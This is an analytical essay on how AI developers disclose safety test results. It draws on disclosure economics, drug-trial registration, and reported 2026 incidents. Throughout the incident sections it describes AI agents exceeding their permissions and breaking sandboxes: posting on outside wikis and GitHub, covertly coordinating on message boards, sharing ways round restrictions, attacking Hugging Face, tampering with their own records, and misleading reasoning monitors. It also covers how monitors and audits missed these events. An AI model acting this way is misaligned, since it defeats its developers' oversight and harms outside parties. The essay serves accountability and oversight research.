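Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why managers keep quiet about information that would affect only their company's share price. One of the answers, which also applies to safety tests, is that a seller with bad news can hide among sellers who have no news (restated in Dye, 2015, *Optimal Disclosure Decisions When There are Penalties for Nondisclosure*). This is possible because, in this model, a seller who has no news can't prove it.

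Take 1,000 developers, each of which has run a certain test with probability 0.5. The results are bad 40 percent of the time, and developers withhold bad results. Of the 500 that ran the test, 300 publish good results and 200 hide bad ones. The other 500 have nothing to publish. An outsider therefore sees 700 silent developers, of which 200, or 29 percent, are hiding a bad result. If p is the chance that a developer ran the test and b is the chance that the result is bad, the formula is:

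chance that silence hides a bad result = pb ÷ (1 − p + pb)

With b at 40 percent, it gives these figures:

| Chance that the developer ran the test | Chance that its silence hides a bad result |
| --- | --- |
| 10% | 4% |
| 50% | 29% |
| 90% | 78% |
| 99% | 98% |
| 100% | 100% |

Silence does reveal a little about the model itself. If the 500 untested models are like the rest, 200 of them would fail the test. That means 400 of the 700 silent developers, or 57 percent, have a model that would fail, compared with 40 percent of all developers. But half of those 400 don't know this because they never tested their models.

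The table suggests that making a test's existence public before the developer runs it would remedy this, without anyone having to find the hidden result. The chance in the left-hand column would then be 100 percent for that test, and staying silent about the result would be as bad for the developer as publishing it.

Penalties for withholding information may not increase disclosure. In Dye's 2015 model, a seller caught withholding information must compensate the buyers, and under a wide range of conditions, raising the compensation makes sellers disclose less often. This is probably because buyers who expect compensation will pay a silent seller more, which makes silence more profitable. A fine paid to the state would not raise the price in this way, so the result casts doubt on relying on customers' lawsuits but not on fines.

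The freedom to hide results can also hurt the party that has it. In an example by Ben-Porath and colleagues, an agent chooses between a project worth 4 for certain and a gamble equally likely to be worth 0 or 6. Sometimes the agent will later have proof of the outcome. Because it could show a 6 and hide a 0, it is tempted to gamble. Observers expect this and lower their opinion of the agent, so it ends up with an average of 3 when it could have had 4. It would be better off with no control over what observers see. An AI developer with nothing to hide might want a public register of tests for the same reason.

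### What happened when medicine registered its trials

Drug companies used to be able to leave a trial unpublished if they disliked the result. *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy* (2008), by Erick Turner and colleagues, measured the effect of this practice for twelve antidepressants. A company that wants to sell a drug in the United States must report all its mid-stage and late-stage trials of that drug to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The researchers could therefore trace each of the 74 trials in the agency's files to see whether it had appeared in a medical journal.

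| FDA's view of the result | Trials | Published accurately | Published as if positive | Not published |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Positive | 38 | 37 | n/a | 1 |
| Negative or questionable | 36 | 3 | 11 | 22 |

A doctor who read the journals would have thought that 94 percent of the trials were positive, but the FDA's figure was 51 percent. The drugs also looked about a third more effective than they were. The researchers couldn't tell whether companies had failed to submit the missing trials or journals had rejected them.

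Trial registration became a requirement in 2005, and a 2007 US law made companies report the results of many trials. An update by Turner, Cipriani and colleagues (2022) examined 30 trials of four newer antidepressants. Journals had accurately reported seven of the fifteen negative trials, compared with about one in ten for the older drugs. Journals also exaggerated the newer drugs' effect half as much as they had the older drugs'.

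Eight of the fifteen negative trials in the update's list have a number in a public registry. All eight appeared in journals, although two appeared in a misleading form. Six of the seven trials without a number never appeared. The theory would predict this, but the sample is tiny. Five of the six missing trials also tested the same drug, so something other than registration may explain the pattern.

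Registration has not made everyone report trial results. According to FDA (2026), 29.6 percent of trials that very probably must report results have submitted none. On March 30 the agency wrote to more than 2,200 companies and researchers about more than 3,000 trials. Enforcement has been light. *FDA refuses to be ghosted on clinical trial data*, by the law firm McDermott, counts 232 preliminary warnings since 2013, eight formal notices and no fines. The agency sent two more letters in October, according to *FDA issues noncompliance letters to 2 biotechs over lack of trial data* (Russo, 2026).

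Since 2022, European law has required sponsors to report a clinical trial's results within a year of its end. Bruckner's *Half of clinical trials of medicines in Europe violate new transparency law* describes a study of the first 234 trials whose results were due. Sponsors reported 116 on time and 20 late, and published no real results for the other 98. The researchers also found 47 "results" documents that left out basic data, such as how many people had taken part, and that apparently no regulator had opened.

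Still, because trials were registered, Bruckner's team could name the 98 missing ones and the FDA knew whom to write to. But the registers haven't made sponsors worse off for staying silent. In Milgrom's model, the buyer notices that something is missing and assumes the worst, whereas few doctors have time to look up unreported trials before writing a prescription.

### Late system cards and missing tests

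When an AI developer releases a model, everyone knows there should be a system card, so the release partly serves the purpose of a trial registry. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published its model card about three weeks later. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 without a system card, saying it was not a frontier model. Elon Musk's xAI released Grok 4 that July and its card in August. Outsiders noticed each gap quickly. Since January 2026, a developer that is late with such a report on a new frontier model may be breaking California law.

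It is hard to notice that a test is missing from a model card. A card with forty good results could be a representative sample or the best forty of two hundred. Economists distinguish selection, choosing the most favorable items from a larger pool of evidence, from concealing the evidence one has. In *The Selective Disclosure of Evidence*, Farina, Fréchette and colleagues (2026) ran an experiment to measure the two effects separately.

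In *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), Shivalika Singh and colleagues found that Meta had privately tried 27 variants on a chatbot popularity ranking, not a safety test, before it released Llama 4. They could count the variants because the comparisons took place on someone else's website. If Meta had run the comparisons on its own machines, outsiders would have seen only the scores it chose to publish.

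Outsiders can expose gaps in a system card by comparing it with a list the developer has already published. OpenAI and Anthropic, for example, publish model specs, which describe how their models should behave. In *Transparency into Model Spec Adherence*, a post for the research organization GovAI, Chan notes that the system card for GPT-5.3 Codex discusses how to stop the model from destroying data but doesn't clearly include a test of whether it stays within the scope its user agreed to, for example by pausing to ask for approval. Chan proposes that for every behavior in the spec, the card should either report a result or explain why there isn't one.

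This would make some omissions visible, but it would not show how many tests of the same behavior the developer had run before choosing one to report. Chan also warns that developers might make their specs vaguer or drop the promises they expect to break. Most developers have no published spec to compare with.

Disclosures about training data have the same weakness. Shen, Liu and colleagues note in *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026) that outsiders can test, though not very reliably, whether a developer trained on a particular book. But outsiders can hardly check the developer's list of training data for omissions without knowing what to test for.

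### Registering AI tests in advance

Pre-registration means recording the plan for a test, with a date others can verify, before running it. *Safety Under Scaffolding*, which registered its own choices in advance, calls the practice "virtually non-existent in AI safety evaluation". AI publication venues don't require it either, according to *Reproducibility* (2025), which argues that they should. It acknowledges that pre-registration can make projects longer and more stressful, but reports that researchers generally recommend it.

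Several proposals would bring preregistration into safety testing. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting tests of chemical and biological dangers, requires a model report to say which results would have changed its conclusion. For full credit, the report must also say whether the developer registered that interpretation beforehand, publicly or with a credible third party. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) asks whether the people who built an evaluation published a plan before they built it. For tests in which people try to provoke harmful behavior, *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) proposes that developers register the kinds of harm, the failure rates the test should be able to detect, the sampling method and the decision criteria before they decide whether to deploy the model.

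A register would also need an entry for each planned test, a deadline for the result, and a record of the number of attempts to help outsiders check completeness. An entry could include a hash of the model's weights, the tools and computing budget the model will have, and the score that would count as alarming. Outsiders could then see that a result was overdue, or that a reassuring result came from the fifth attempt.

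AI developers could cheat such a register more easily than drug companies can. A late-stage drug trial needs hundreds of patients and the cooperation of doctors and hospitals, so a company can hardly run one in secret before registering it. An AI developer can run its test privately in four chip-hours and register it only if the model passed, so its public record would show no failures. Outsiders can be sure that a registered test took place, but registration doesn't help them learn about unregistered ones.

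A fixed list of compulsory tests would solve part of this problem. If every developer had to run the same twenty tests on every frontier model, outsiders would expect twenty results, and a missing one would count against the developer whether it had hidden the result or skipped the test. The developer could still practise on the tests beforehand, unless someone else held the questions. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* proposes that independent bodies keep sets of unpublished tests, mainly because public ones lose their value as models improve. A body that also ran the tests could count how many times it had tested each model.

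A fixed list of tests can cover only the dangers its authors have thought of. Some of the most important findings of 2026, including the break-in at Hugging Face, were not things any test was meant to measure. Developers also have an incentive to train their models for the listed tests, which makes good results less informative.

Openness can also discourage testing. *Hidden Testing and Selective Disclosure of Evidence* (Herresthal, 2020) models someone who runs one test after another to win approval from a more cautious decision maker. If the decision maker can watch the tests, the tester may stop early, even when further tests could have benefited both. A later version (Herresthal, 2022) applies the model to product safety and finds that hidden testing can leave both sides better off.

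An AI company's staff might similarly stop looking for problems if every exploratory test went on the public record. Requiring a minimum amount of testing would limit the damage. The rules could also require registration only for tests that support a release decision or a published safety claim. Developers would log exploratory tests internally and have to report anything serious. The public would again be relying on the developer for those findings, but the developer would have less reason to avoid looking for problems.

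### Developers' reasons for withholding results

Developers have some good reasons not to publish everything. A detailed account of how a model helped with a biological weapon could help someone build one. Chan notes that a list of the measurements a company uses to monitor its models could help attackers get around its safety filters. Training methods that make a model behave well also make it more useful, so companies treat them as trade secrets.

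These are mostly reasons to keep a result's contents confidential, and outsiders can learn that a result exists without seeing it. A developer could publish that it planned 40 tests, reported 38 and withheld two for security reasons, and give the full results to a regulator. If even the plan is sensitive, the developer could publish a hash of it before testing and show the regulator the original later. The regulator could then check that nobody had rewritten the plan after seeing the results. Chan similarly suggests that the public version of a document could be more heavily redacted than the version for a government client.

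Developers can also argue that raw results mislead people. According to Chan, the difference between following a spec 95 percent and 98 percent of the time may mean little, and different developers' scores may not be comparable. A low score may mean that the behavior is hard to instill, not that the developer tried too little. Sometimes the test itself is faulty. But a developer that decides which results are meaningful after seeing them will find it easier to spot faults in a test that went badly than in one that went well. It could instead publish the result with an explanation, or state beforehand what would make a test invalid and let someone else apply those criteria.

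But when reporting is confidential, the public has to trust the regulator to notice what is missing. European regulators had a public register of drug trials and the power to punish sponsors, yet it was Bruckner's team that found the documents without basic data. Outsiders could not have found them if the register had been confidential. The European Medicines Agency has since begun to email sponsors when their results fall due and to show national regulators which trials are overdue, according to TranspariMED's *European Medicines Agency takes rapid action on missing clinical trial results*.

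## What did the incidents of 2026 show about undisclosed safety findings?

In late August 2026, two researchers searching the web for signs of unauthorized AI agents found thousands of messages on a German wiki for programmers. An agent is an AI model that works through a task on its own, using tools such as a web browser. The messages came from OpenAI's agents, and some people at the company already knew about them. OpenAI had not told the public, although that same month it published a long report on another incident involving its agents, the break-in at Hugging Face.

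### The German wiki

The site, DSEwiki, had received about 20 edits in the previous decade, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). The researchers think OpenAI had given its agents timed questions to answer by looking things up online. The agents were supposed to read web pages but not write on them. They found that some old wikis accept edits in a way this restriction didn't block, and began leaving each other answers and tips for getting around OpenAI's other restrictions.

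The table draws mainly on a timeline in Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI and the Wiki Incident*.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
| --- | --- |
| May 11 | Agents first try to edit a wiki |
| May 24 | They succeed on DSEwiki |
| June 16–22 | Activity peaks; the moderator deletes pages and the agents make backups |
| June 21–22 | Visitors from OpenAI's internet addresses appear, and the activity dies out |
| June 26 | Start of the period that OpenAI later opens to outside reviewers |
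| July 11–13 | Other OpenAI agents attack Hugging Face |
| July 21 | OpenAI discloses that its models were responsible |
| August 26 | OpenAI and the outside reviewers publish reports on the attack |
| August 31 | OpenAI answers a letter from members of Congress without mentioning the wiki |
| September 4 | The researchers publish, and Reuters reports that OpenAI had known for weeks |
| September 5 | OpenAI acknowledges that it did not disclose the incident |

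News reports gave different counts of the messages. Seetharaman and Satter reported more than 15,000 edits in their Reuters story, *OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring*. SiliconANGLE gives roughly 17,000 posts on DSEwiki, and tbreak gives the researchers' total as roughly 18,000. The agents had also tried a cluster of related wikis, so they most likely left about 17,000 posts on DSEwiki and about 1,000 elsewhere. Some outlets reported that all 18,000 were on DSEwiki. According to *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki*, the agents used 3,700 different names, but one agent could use several, so this isn't a count of agents.

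Two people told Reuters that OpenAI officials had learned of the wiki weeks earlier and had kept it quiet while executives dealt with the Hugging Face attack. The visits from OpenAI's addresses, nearly eleven weeks before the story, suggest that someone at the company may have known for longer, but they don't show what that person understood or told anyone else.

OpenAI first said it could not comment on findings that Reuters and the researchers would not show it in advance. But it could have said whether it knew about the wiki without seeing those findings. It also said that the wiki had nothing to do with Hugging Face and so did not belong in a report on that attack. After confirming the incident, OpenAI said it had treated the wiki as misalignment similar to cases it had already shared, whereas the attack on Hugging Face had called for an ordinary security response. The Next Web's *OpenAI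 confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* treats this as a real distinction, because only the attack had security consequences for another company.

Four people told Reuters that colleagues, including legal advisers, had resisted efforts to widen the internal investigation. OpenAI denied that its legal team had discouraged investigation of the incident. *OpenAI's AI agents hijacked a German wiki* (Nolan, 2026) goes further, reporting that employees said executives had pressed them to keep quiet. OpenAI's denial concerns its lawyers and the investigation, so it doesn't settle whether executives chose to keep the wiki incident from the public.

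OpenAI was right that it had disclosed similar behavior. At a security conference in August, it said that its agents had used unsanctioned message boards during training since May. It did not say that agents had covered a stranger's website with thousands of messages. Stan (2026), in *Nobody's monitoring caught OpenAI's German wiki breakout*, argues that the company published categories of risk but withheld individual instances. Once a developer has described a category, it can treat each new instance as already disclosed, and outsiders never learn how many instances there were or how serious the worst one was.

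### Looking for more sites

The researchers worked without inside access or a tip, using a form of tracing with a public website as the independent record. The wiki's edit history let them rebuild pages that the moderator had deleted.

Other people then looked for further sites by searching for the strings of data, usernames and obscure research questions found on the German wiki, such as how common cancer is in Iowa. Satter and Seetharaman, in *OpenAI’s rogue agents used at least 10 more sites for unauthorized comms*, compared the results of six investigations. One investigator counted at least 10 further sites, another 18, and the original researchers 23. The sites included a high school chemistry wiki and the personal websites of two Polish tech workers. Much of this remains unconfirmed. Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) reported that a group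 of volunteers had found likely activity on at least 14 sites but could not connect most of its new finds to any company.

Capture-recapture would not work well here because many of the investigators started from the same wiki, so their lists are not independent. The investigators would probably all miss a site where agents had used other names and worked on other questions. They would also miss anything agents did on private services or inside OpenAI. "We have no idea how much is out there," said Sydney Von Arx, one of the original researchers.

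OpenAI told Reuters that a broader review had so far "not identified other activity matching the severity or scale of Hugging Face". The company could have made the same statement about its records while keeping the wiki secret, because it considered the wiki less serious than the Hugging Face attack.

### The review of the Hugging Face attack

Outsiders examined the Hugging Face attack much more closely. Two staff members from METR, the evaluation organization, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, worked at OpenAI's offices for six days in July and August. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes what they found. During a test of hacking ability, about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from each other set up a message board inside Artifactory, the company's internal store of software packages.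 About 700 of them joined the attack. Most were copies of an unreleased research model.

OpenAI set the period under review, June 26 to July 13. It said that a model first gained administrator access to Artifactory on June 26 and that the last meaningful attack on Hugging Face took place on July 13. The reviewers' remit did not include checking whether any model had gained that access earlier. The wiki activity, which involved a different task, had died out four days before the period began.

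The two sides also agreed on seven questions. Six resembled questions that METR had already published for investigations like this one, and OpenAI asked for the seventh. METR's published list also included a question about whether the behavior belonged to a broader pattern of similar incidents. The agreement left out that question, which was the one most likely to have led the reviewers to the wiki. Mowshowitz sees the exclusion as part of a cover-up. The stated reason for the start date is unrelated to the wiki, but whatever OpenAI intended, perfect answers to all seven questions would not have revealed the wiki.

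Within those limits, the reviewers tried to find out how much they were missing. They had a copy of the board, with more than 70,000 messages and files, and a set of transcripts that each recorded one agent's reasoning and actions. OpenAI first supplied about 80 transcripts and then about 200 more, roughly 285 in total. Its staff had chosen the transcripts by searching for signs of the steps in the intrusion, so the selection depended on what OpenAI already thought those steps were.

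If the transcripts were complete, the reviewers should have been able to find where an agent wrote each message on the board. They picked 100 messages at random, found that 15 concerned the attack on Hugging Face, and traced only three of those to a transcript. OpenAI searched more thoroughly and traced six. It then repeated the test on about 300 messages that were clearly about the attack, traced 25 percent of them, and estimated that the transcripts contained roughly 30 percent of the relevant activity.

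METR had asked for broader data on August 3. OpenAI preferred to proceed with what it had already provided, because collecting the rest would take substantial time, and METR agreed on condition that its report described the gap. In its draft of August 7, METR warned that the reviewers might be missing important events. On August 12 OpenAI sent its own estimate of the gap and invited the reviewers back. This time it gave them the 1,196 transcripts of the hacking test from July 7 to 13 that mentioned the location of the main board, some of which they already had. Because the search rule was so simple, the reviewers could work out what it should have found and what it would have missed.

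### What the tracing test measured

The reviewers then drew another 100 messages at random from the same week. They traced 93 to the exact action that produced each one. For another six, they found an agent or automated script that had probably produced the message, but not the moment it did. They could not find an author for the last one.

METR concluded that agents in its dataset were responsible for well over 95 percent of the activity on the board, and that the transcripts recorded a bit over 90 percent of it. The second figure is lower because many transcripts had gaps, some from resets of an agent's software environment. Both figures are uncertain because the sample had only 100 messages. One message had an author missing from the dataset, so the true value of the first figure could be as low as about 95 percent, at 95 percent confidence. The reviewers traced 93 messages to an exact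 action, which puts the same lower limit for the second figure at about 87 percent.

| Estimate | What it measures | What it leaves out |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Well over 95% | Board activity by agents whose transcripts METR had | Missing parts of those transcripts |
| A bit over 90% | Board activity that the transcripts actually record | Agents that attacked without using the board |
| At least 95% (OpenAI's own estimate) | Unsanctioned messages in Artifactory that went through the main board | Messages outside Artifactory |

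METR found OpenAI's estimate in the last row plausible but did not investigate it carefully. If it is right, the transcripts record at least about 86 percent of the unsanctioned messages in Artifactory. The agents also passed files to each other through outside services. METR believes this was a small share of the total but based this on the same transcripts, so an agent that used only an outside service could be missing from both the transcripts and the estimate. The sample also left out files and covered only one week.

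The test was still much better evidence than an attestation. OpenAI attested that the transcripts were unredacted, and the reviewers could not search its systems to check. But if OpenAI had withheld an active agent's transcript, the agent's messages would still have been on the board without a matching transcript. To hide the omission, someone would have had to remove those messages too. The test could not rule that out, because both records came from OpenAI, but it did expose the gap in the first set of transcripts. There is no sign that anyone created that gap on purpose.

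Many of the transcripts ran to millions of tokens, and the reviewers could read only a small part of them themselves. AI agents based on GPT-5.6 Sol did most of the analysis. About 5 percent of the agents involved in the attack had been based on the same model, and METR could not rule out that it gave misleading answers. Misleading answers matter less for tracing than for broad searches, because a person can check a claimed match at a specific place in a transcript but has nothing specific to check when a search reports no deception. The reviewers discovered only on their third visit that agents had tried to interfere with their own records, which an early search for deception had missed.

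The arrangement also depended on OpenAI's goodwill. OpenAI could redact non-public information from the report, though METR stated that, except where it said otherwise, nothing important to its conclusions was missing. METR acknowledged that it had considered whether its report might discourage other developers from inviting reviewers, and that this affected some drafting decisions, but it stood by its findings. Senator Blumenthal (2026) wrote to OpenAI on September 9 that he was troubled by reports that it had restricted independent auditing.

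### OpenAI's reporting framework

On September 16, OpenAI published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, along with reports on six further incidents. Fried and Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI discloses six new AI safety incidents*, report that any employee may flag a suspected case for the safety and alignment teams to review. OpenAI promises to publish within six business days if the teams judge the case ready for disclosure, or within 12 if it needs a minor investigation. Larger investigations, which will generally be for complex cases involving other organizations, take longer. Employees who think an incident should be public but are overruled can take the matter to senior leadership.

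OpenAI already had a procedure for incidents that it might have to report by law, set out in the section of its *Frontier Governance Framework* on identifying critical safety incidents and reporting them externally. The new framework, by contrast, is voluntary and appears to cover behavior that would not count as a critical safety incident. Fried and Sabin report that it favors transparency even when an incident's significance is uncertain. If staff had applied that principle in June, the public might have learned about the wiki that month. But DSEwiki belonged to someone else, so the case could have gone to the slowest track, and legal or security obligations can delay publication further.

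The deadlines also don't help with a case that nobody flags. OpenAI described the six incidents as behavior it had observed in the last six months, while Fried and Sabin date the earliest to October 2025, eleven months before publication. If both are right, the October case went unnoticed for more than four months. OpenAI's own staff also decide what counts as misalignment. Outsiders could judge those decisions better if the company regularly published how many cases employees flagged, how many it disclosed and how many it rejected.

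### How Anthropic searched its records

According to Anthropic, the review that followed OpenAI's disclosure began on July 23 and identified the first three break-ins by Claude the next day. The company notified its evaluation partner and the affected organizations on July 27. A day's search had found a break-in that had gone unnoticed since April, so probably nobody had looked before.

Anthropic widened that search to about 481 million transcripts after it turned out to have missed a fourth break-in. The wider set included everything from its Frontier Red Team, which tests models for dangerous abilities, as well as many evaluations unrelated to hacking and records of reinforcement learning. Anthropic first scanned these transcripts for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses. The scan found none in about 98 percent of them, so Claude reviewed only the rest.

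This was a sensible way to look for break-ins over the internet, but it wasn't a search for every safety finding. The first stage would have excluded a model that hid a mistake from its developer while working offline. The second stage could also have missed cases. Anthropic found that some of its newer monitors, which read a model's reasoning, would have missed the break-in by Claude Mythos 5 because they were misled by the model's repeated statements that it was in a simulation. The wider search did find that case again.

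Anthropic's agreement with METR is broader than OpenAI's was. It gives METR access to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and allows employees to share confidential information. The agreement initially runs for eight weeks, but Anthropic says it intends to give METR as much time as METR thinks necessary. A reviewer with those terms at OpenAI could have examined transcripts from June. Anthropic also promised to publish findings about model behavior regularly, with clear criteria for what it reports and when.

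### Who noticed, and who had to report

| Event | Who noticed it | Time until the developer's role became public |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Attack on Hugging Face | The victim | 10 days |
| German wiki | Apparently someone at OpenAI in June; outside researchers in August | 15 weeks |
| Anthropic's first three break-ins | Anthropic, after OpenAI's disclosure | Up to four months |
| Anthropic's fourth break-in | Anthropic, while collecting records for METR | About eight months |
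| OpenAI's six further incidents | OpenAI | Up to 11 months |

The quickest disclosure concerned an attack that the victim had already noticed and made public. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) notes that the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, also reported an incident from its testing of Claude Mythos 5 on August 4. Because the institute ran the test itself, it did not have to wait for Anthropic to find or publish anything. Most of the other incidents came to light because a developer searched its own files.

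American law would probably not have required OpenAI to report the wiki. Nobody was hurt, so the only California reporting category that could apply is deception that gets around a developer's controls and materially increases catastrophic risk. The agents discussed how to avoid detection, but OpenAI could argue that sharing answers to research questions did not make a catastrophe more likely. Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project, an AI watchdog, told Nolan that the US transparency laws passed so far would not cover these events.

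EU law may have required OpenAI to report the wiki incident. OpenAI did send the European Commission a report, as Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier confirmed on September 7. He said that reports must be precise about the measures a company intends to take, but he would not say when this one had arrived. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* calls timing the central question, because the AI Act requires companies to report serious incidents "without undue delay". If OpenAI filed in June or July, the Commission had information that the public did not. If it filed after September 4, outside researchers had already uncovered the incident. The report is confidential, so the public can't tell which happened.

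It is also unclear whether the wiki counted as a serious incident. The Next Web observed that it doesn't fit neatly into any of the categories in the EU's Code of Practice, which OpenAI has signed. If the Code's 15-day limit had applied and OpenAI had become aware on June 22, its report would have been due on July 7, the day OpenAI began the test runs that led to the attack on Hugging Face. In draft guidance (2025), the European Commission explains what a serious incident is for high-risk AI systems but says the guidance does not cover reports on general-purpose models. The Commission has published a template for those reports, according to MLex's *EU provides template for reporting serious incidents involving AI models*, but it helps only developers that have already decided they must report.

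Von Arx doubts that the Hugging Face attack would have happened if OpenAI had disclosed the wiki, but this is hard to know. The people who could have changed the July test worked at OpenAI, so a warning between its teams might have helped as much as a public one.

Lawmakers could make the duty clearer by requiring a report whenever a model acts on someone else's computer system without authorization, even if no one is harmed. Such a rule would have covered the wiki, the attack on Hugging Face and all four of Anthropic's break-ins. Outsiders could partly check compliance, because the owners of those systems often have their own records. But the rule would probably have covered only three of OpenAI's six further incidents, those in which models uploaded files to public hosting services or tried to use leaked credentials. The other three took place inside OpenAI. In one, an unreleased model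 wrote instructions in its own summaries to ignore its developer's messages, and only OpenAI had the records that contained them.

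## Can an outsider tell whether a model was used before it was reviewed?

An outsider could tell by comparing the dates in two complete records from the developer, one of every time anyone loaded a set of weights and one of every review. But the developer may not have complete records, and it isn't obvious which activities count as use.

### How a model comes into use

A developer runs a model long before training ends. During reinforcement learning the model often has a web browser or a command line, so it is already taking actions while it trains. Most checkpoints from a run are stored and never loaded again, and few reach customers. Researchers query some to see how training is going, and evaluation teams test others. A promising one may start writing code for the company's engineers or generating training data for another model.

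Developers' frameworks mostly require a review late in this process. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) describes some of the rules. Under Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's risk reports will cover internal models that may pose risks beyond those of its public ones. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework applies to any internal agent that substantially advances the frontier of capability. Before Anthropic put Claude Mythos Preview into wide internal use, it set aside 24 hours to test the model's alignment under stress. The developer decides what counts as a substantial advance or wide use, so a few researchers could apparently work with a checkpoint for weeks before any of these reviews was due.

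Reviews can also miss problems that appear in use. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an unreleased model that a limited group of staff used for long tasks. It behaved in ways the company's existing tests had not caught, so OpenAI paused access, built new tests from the failures and let a limited group use it again. In one internal evaluation, the model was told to post its results only on Slack, the messaging service the company uses. It spent an hour finding a hole in its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it, and then posted the results on GitHub, a public site.

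OpenAI argues that limited, monitored use finds failures that no fixed set of tests can anticipate. This is reasonable, but it makes early use part of the review. An outsider would then need to know both the date of each approval and what it allowed.

### Matching loads against approvals

Suppose a developer lets its safety testers run any checkpoint but allows other uses of a checkpoint only after a review has approved it. An inspector examines five checkpoints from one training run and identifies each by its hash.

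| Checkpoint | Saved | Approved | First loaded | Loaded by | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | March 2 | Never | Never | Nobody | Not used |
| 2 | March 9 | Never | March 10 | Safety testers | Allowed as a test |
| 3 | March 16 | March 24 | March 19 | A researcher | Five days early |
| 4 | March 23 | March 27 | March 28 | Coding agents | After approval |
| 5 | March 30 | April 3 | April 6 | All staff | After approval |

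An inspector who visited in May and saw only the list of approvals would find nothing wrong, because checkpoint 3 had its approval by then. She needs the dates to see that the researcher broke the rule, and she needs to know what the researcher did in those five days. Asking the model forty questions is much less worrying than letting it run as an agent with internet access, but a log of loaded weights records the same entry for both.

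A developer could also backdate its approvals. To show that it hasn't, it could send an outside body a hash of each approval on the day it was given. A lower-precision copy of checkpoint 3 would have a hash that matches none of the five rows, so the inspector should ask about every hash in the usage record that she can't link to a review, as well as every load that came too early.

### When the usage record has gaps

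Random gaps in the log are unlikely to hide a model that people use repeatedly. If the researcher loaded checkpoint 3 once on each of the five days, and the log had a 90 percent chance of recording each load, the chance that it missed all five would be one in 100,000.

But gaps usually have a cause. The log might cover the machines that serve approved models to staff but not the research cluster where this researcher worked, in which case it would miss all five loads. If the researcher moved to the logged machines on March 25, the log would show that as the date of first use, one day after approval, and the violation would look like compliance.

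Compute accounting would not reveal the early use either. A model with a trillion weights, at two bytes each, needs at least 25 chips with 80 gigabytes of memory. Running it on 25 chips for eight hours a day over five days uses only 1,000 of the 12 million chip-hours that a fleet of 100,000 chips has in that time. The inspector would do better to trace, by taking a random sample of jobs from the scheduler, or of large reads from the storage system that holds the weights, and checking that each appears in the usage record.

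Even with full access to its own systems and every reason to look, OpenAI had trouble finding all its running checkpoints in an emergency. After the attack on Hugging Face, according to OpenAI's technical report, staff reported by July 23 that they had shut down all work involving the family of research models responsible and locked down the weights. On July 29, they shut down a newly identified, low-traffic checkpoint from the same family.

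The report also shows that a log can fail to identify the user. Many research jobs shared one credential for Artifactory, OpenAI's package store, so nobody could tell from the credential alone which job had made a request. Agents can also interfere with records. Responders removed 22 administrator accounts that models had created in Artifactory, and a usage log that such an account could alter would be weak evidence unless the tampering could be detected.

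### The prototype of July 2026

The model that carried out most of the Hugging Face attack was a research prototype, which OpenAI called its "highly-persistent internal model". When Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion, it did not know which model was behind it (Axios, *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models*, 2026). The public seems to have first heard of the prototype the following week, on July 21, when OpenAI (2026) blamed GPT-5.6 Sol and "an even more capable pre-release model". A week after that post, OpenAI added that the second model was an internal prototype and "was never intended for public release".

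Outsiders may have thought they already knew of the prototype behind the Hugging Face attack. In May, OpenAI had announced that an unreleased model had disproved Erdős's unit distance conjecture, a famous problem in geometry. This was the long-running model that later posted its results on GitHub. Fortune (2026) reported that it was also the model behind the attack, but the dates fit poorly. The announcement came around May 20, while OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says that reinforcement learning for the prototype and several other research models began during May and June. OpenAI also wrote on July 20 that it had seen no serious circumvention of safeguards since restoring access to the long-running model several weeks earlier. If the two models were the same, that statement was wrong, because the attack had ended on July 13. They were probably different models,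 though one may have been derived from the other.

The August 26 reports added that the prototype was comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, that OpenAI had trained it to be persistent and to work with other agents, and that only a small number of staff used it, for internal research. They also revealed another unreleased model, from the same family as OpenAI's next model, Astra. On July 19, agents running this second model found key material that earlier agents had left behind and used it to regain administrator access to the package store.

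None of this establishes whether anyone used the prototype before a review. OpenAI's reports don't appear to give a date on which anyone approved it for internal use. METR's reviewers weren't tasked with finding out whether the prototype might have contributed to products indirectly, for example by generating training data, and OpenAI redacted some of what the reviewers wrote about how the company had trained and used it.

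The check in the example might well have found nothing wrong. Agents in OpenAI's training runs were already leaving each other messages in May, and the prototype attacked Hugging Face during a test of its hacking ability, but neither counts as early use if a rule exempts training and tests. Banning all use of a model before its review would be unworkable, because reviews depend on tests. A better rule would set conditions for any run in which the model has tools, whatever the run is for.

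Before the incident, OpenAI used software to monitor the written reasoning of models in many training runs and most internal coding work, but not in the tests that led to the attack. It now requires such monitoring whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools in reinforcement learning or evaluation, and estimates that its current system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. OpenAI also says in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it requires stronger evidence of aligned behavior throughout training. An inspector could check the monitoring rule by matching each run that used tools to a monitoring record, without having to decide when use of the model began.

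### What four companies showed METR

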